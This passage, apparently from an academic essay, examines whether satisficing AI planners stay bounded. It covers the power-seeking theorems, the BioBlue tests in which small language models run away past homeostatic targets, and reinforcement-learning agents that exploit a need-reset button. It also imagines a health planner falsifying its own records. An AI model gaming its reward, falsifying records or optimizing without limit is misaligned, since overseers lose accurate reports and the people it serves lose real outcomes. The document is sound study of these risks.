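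A satisficer that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 5 survives as often, on average, as the maximizer. In the two orders where dying is worth 0, it always survives. In the other four, it accepts death and one of the fruits, so it survives half the time. Averaged over all six, it survives two-thirds of the time. Survival is more common because it leaves more outcomes open, and this holds for any decision rule that reshuffling the utilities can redirect from death to the other outcomes.

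The result undermines the hope that a satisficing planner will be harmless because it is indifferent to further gains. It doesn't imply that the planner will lose this indifference. The planner could treat 1,000 life-years and 1,001 as equally good and still hold on to its budget and vans, because most targets are easier to reach with them.

This is more worrying if the designer's goal is typical. Turner and Tadepalli count every reshuffling of the utilities equally, but a designer picks one goal for a reason, and their theorem can't show what that goal leads to. Their argument also applies less to a planner that picks the acceptable plan with the least disordering potential. Changing that planner's target would redirect it to powerful positions only if no modest plan was good enough.

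### Do present systems stop at a target?

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether trained models stop when they should, which arguments about ideal agents don't show. They gave two small language models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, tasks modelled on homeostasis, the way a body keeps quantities such as temperature within a healthy range.

In the simplest task, the model had to keep one number near a target. At each step, the number drifted at random and the model chose how much to add. The model earned one point for each unit it added, but if the number was more than ten units from the target, it lost ten points for each unit of that distance. It could see its whole history, with rewards and penalties shown separately. Each of the two models did ten runs of 100 steps, and both mostly succeeded.

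When managing two independent numbers, both models sometimes started well and then pushed one number far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini handled both numbers correctly for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second until it was more than 220 above the target. In another, it added 15, then 20, then 25, and kept increasing the amount with a few interruptions. By step 99, it was adding 325 at a time and the number was 10,984 too high. That step earned 325 points for the units added and lost about 110,000.

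In a related task, the models divided ten units per step between two goals whose rewards diminished as the totals grew. They often gave everything to one goal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku ended with totals of 1,076 and 154, though a more balanced split would have given a higher reward. A hint in the instructions about balancing the goals helped but didn't stop the failures.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose conclude that the models resemble runaway optimizers and haven't merely become incoherent. The behaviour does look like runaway optimization, but its cause is less clear. A model that adds 15, 20, 25 and 30 may just be continuing a pattern in its own history, which is one explanation they consider. A habit of repeating its own patterns would make a model unreliable at following any rule, including a rule to maximize, and wouldn't show that it is optimizing for more.

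The evidence is also limited because Pihlakas and Kuriakose read the logs by hand and report typical failures instead of failure rates, and because far more capable models have appeared since the two they tested. Their results do show that a language model told to stay near a target may not do so, even when it loses points for overshooting and has already shown that it can do the task.

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, found a different kind of failure in small reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error. Metoyer trained the agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. They earned reward for finishing the task and for relieving three "needs" that built up over time, which were to explore, pick things up and open doors. The total reward from relief could never exceed 0.75.

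Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset their needs to zero. With the button available, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. This happened even though the button alone could earn at most 0.75, while the best routes, which involved pressing it once or twice and then finishing the task, earned at least 1.46. In a second environment, the agents learned the task in 0 of 20 runs with the button and 20 of 20 without it. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, they learned the task in every run of that test.

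The agents with the button behaved almost randomly rather than running out of control, so they missed most of the reward. This is a failure of learning, and a better learner might avoid it. But it counts against the assumption that agents won't exploit a capped reward because there is so little to gain. A health planner that could edit its own records might learn to enter 1,000 life-years instead of carrying out the vaccinations.

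Both experiments test whether a bounded goal keeps an agent's behaviour within bounds, which the safety argument requires. But they don't show what a current model would do with the nurse's improvement, because neither offers a satisfied agent a harmless extra unit. In *BioBlue*, going too far above the target is bad by design, and Metoyer's agents mostly never finished.

### The designer's reasons and the agent's

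Even if the planner has no good reason to turn down the nurse's life-year, its designer could have had a good reason to build a planner that would.

Suppose the chance of a flawed plan is 10%. On average, a maximizer would secure 1,030 true life-years, and a planner that picks at random from the acceptable plans would secure about 1,098. A designer who wants as many life-years as possible should therefore build the random planner. This choice is consistent with the designer's goal because it determines how the planner will behave in every situation it might meet, including those in which its measure is wrong.

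This argument supports indifference only where it reduces the risk, which comes from ranking a large number of plans by a faulty measure and choosing the top one. The nurse's route is a single change that someone other than the planner proposed and that people can check, so refusing it doesn't make a disaster less likely. The designer therefore has a reason to build a planner that doesn't search for the 1,001st life-year, but not one that declines it when a person offers it. The argument also doesn't justify indifference to losses, such as scrapping a clinic that already works.

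Checks can fail too, so the planner shouldn't accept everything that passes them. If a flawed change could lose 1,600 life-years, a gain of one isn't worth taking unless the chance that a change which passed is flawed is below about 1 in 1,600. If a new van route could lose at most 20 life-years, the same gain is worth taking as long as that chance is below about 5%. The risk depends on how much the change could alter, which can be a great deal even when the measured gain is small. A plan that gains one life-year by reorganizing every hospital in the region deserves more suspicion than one that gains ten by adding a clinic.

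A critic might say that the designer should build a better maximizer instead. An agent designed to allow for errors in its measure would treat a forecast of 5,000 as a sign that something had gone wrong and choose the sound plan worth 1,200. It would do so for the same reasons the designer would, and it would accept the nurse's life-year without a special rule.

That would be the better design if the agent could reliably judge its own errors. Suppose one plan measures 1,250 life-years and the best alternative is certain to yield 1,200. The first plan is worth 1,250 if it is sound and −500 if it is flawed, so taking it is right only if the chance of a flaw is below about 3%. An agent that puts the chance at 1% will take it. If the real chance is 20%, the plan is worth only 900 on average, and the agent's overconfidence loses an average of 300 life-years. Choosing randomly among acceptable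 plans doesn't require anyone to know which plan is flawed, but it does require most of them to be sound.

This is the strongest reason for a designer to give the agent a disposition that the agent can't justify from its own point of view. If the agent dropped its restraint whenever it judged the measure to be safe, it would drop it in just those cases where it was wrong about the measure. The designer can instead leave that judgment to people, who may also be wrong but don't have to rely on the planner's records.

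The patient who loses a life-year can fairly ask why. If nobody could have checked her gain, the designer can answer that she, like everybody else in the region, was safer with a planner that didn't pursue every measured improvement. The designer can't justify her loss to her if the planner refused the gain even after people had checked it.

The answer can also go out of date. If better records cut the chance of a flawed plan from 10% to 2%, a maximizer would secure 1,166 life-years and the random planner about 1,100. The region would then lose about 66 life-years each year until somebody changed the design.
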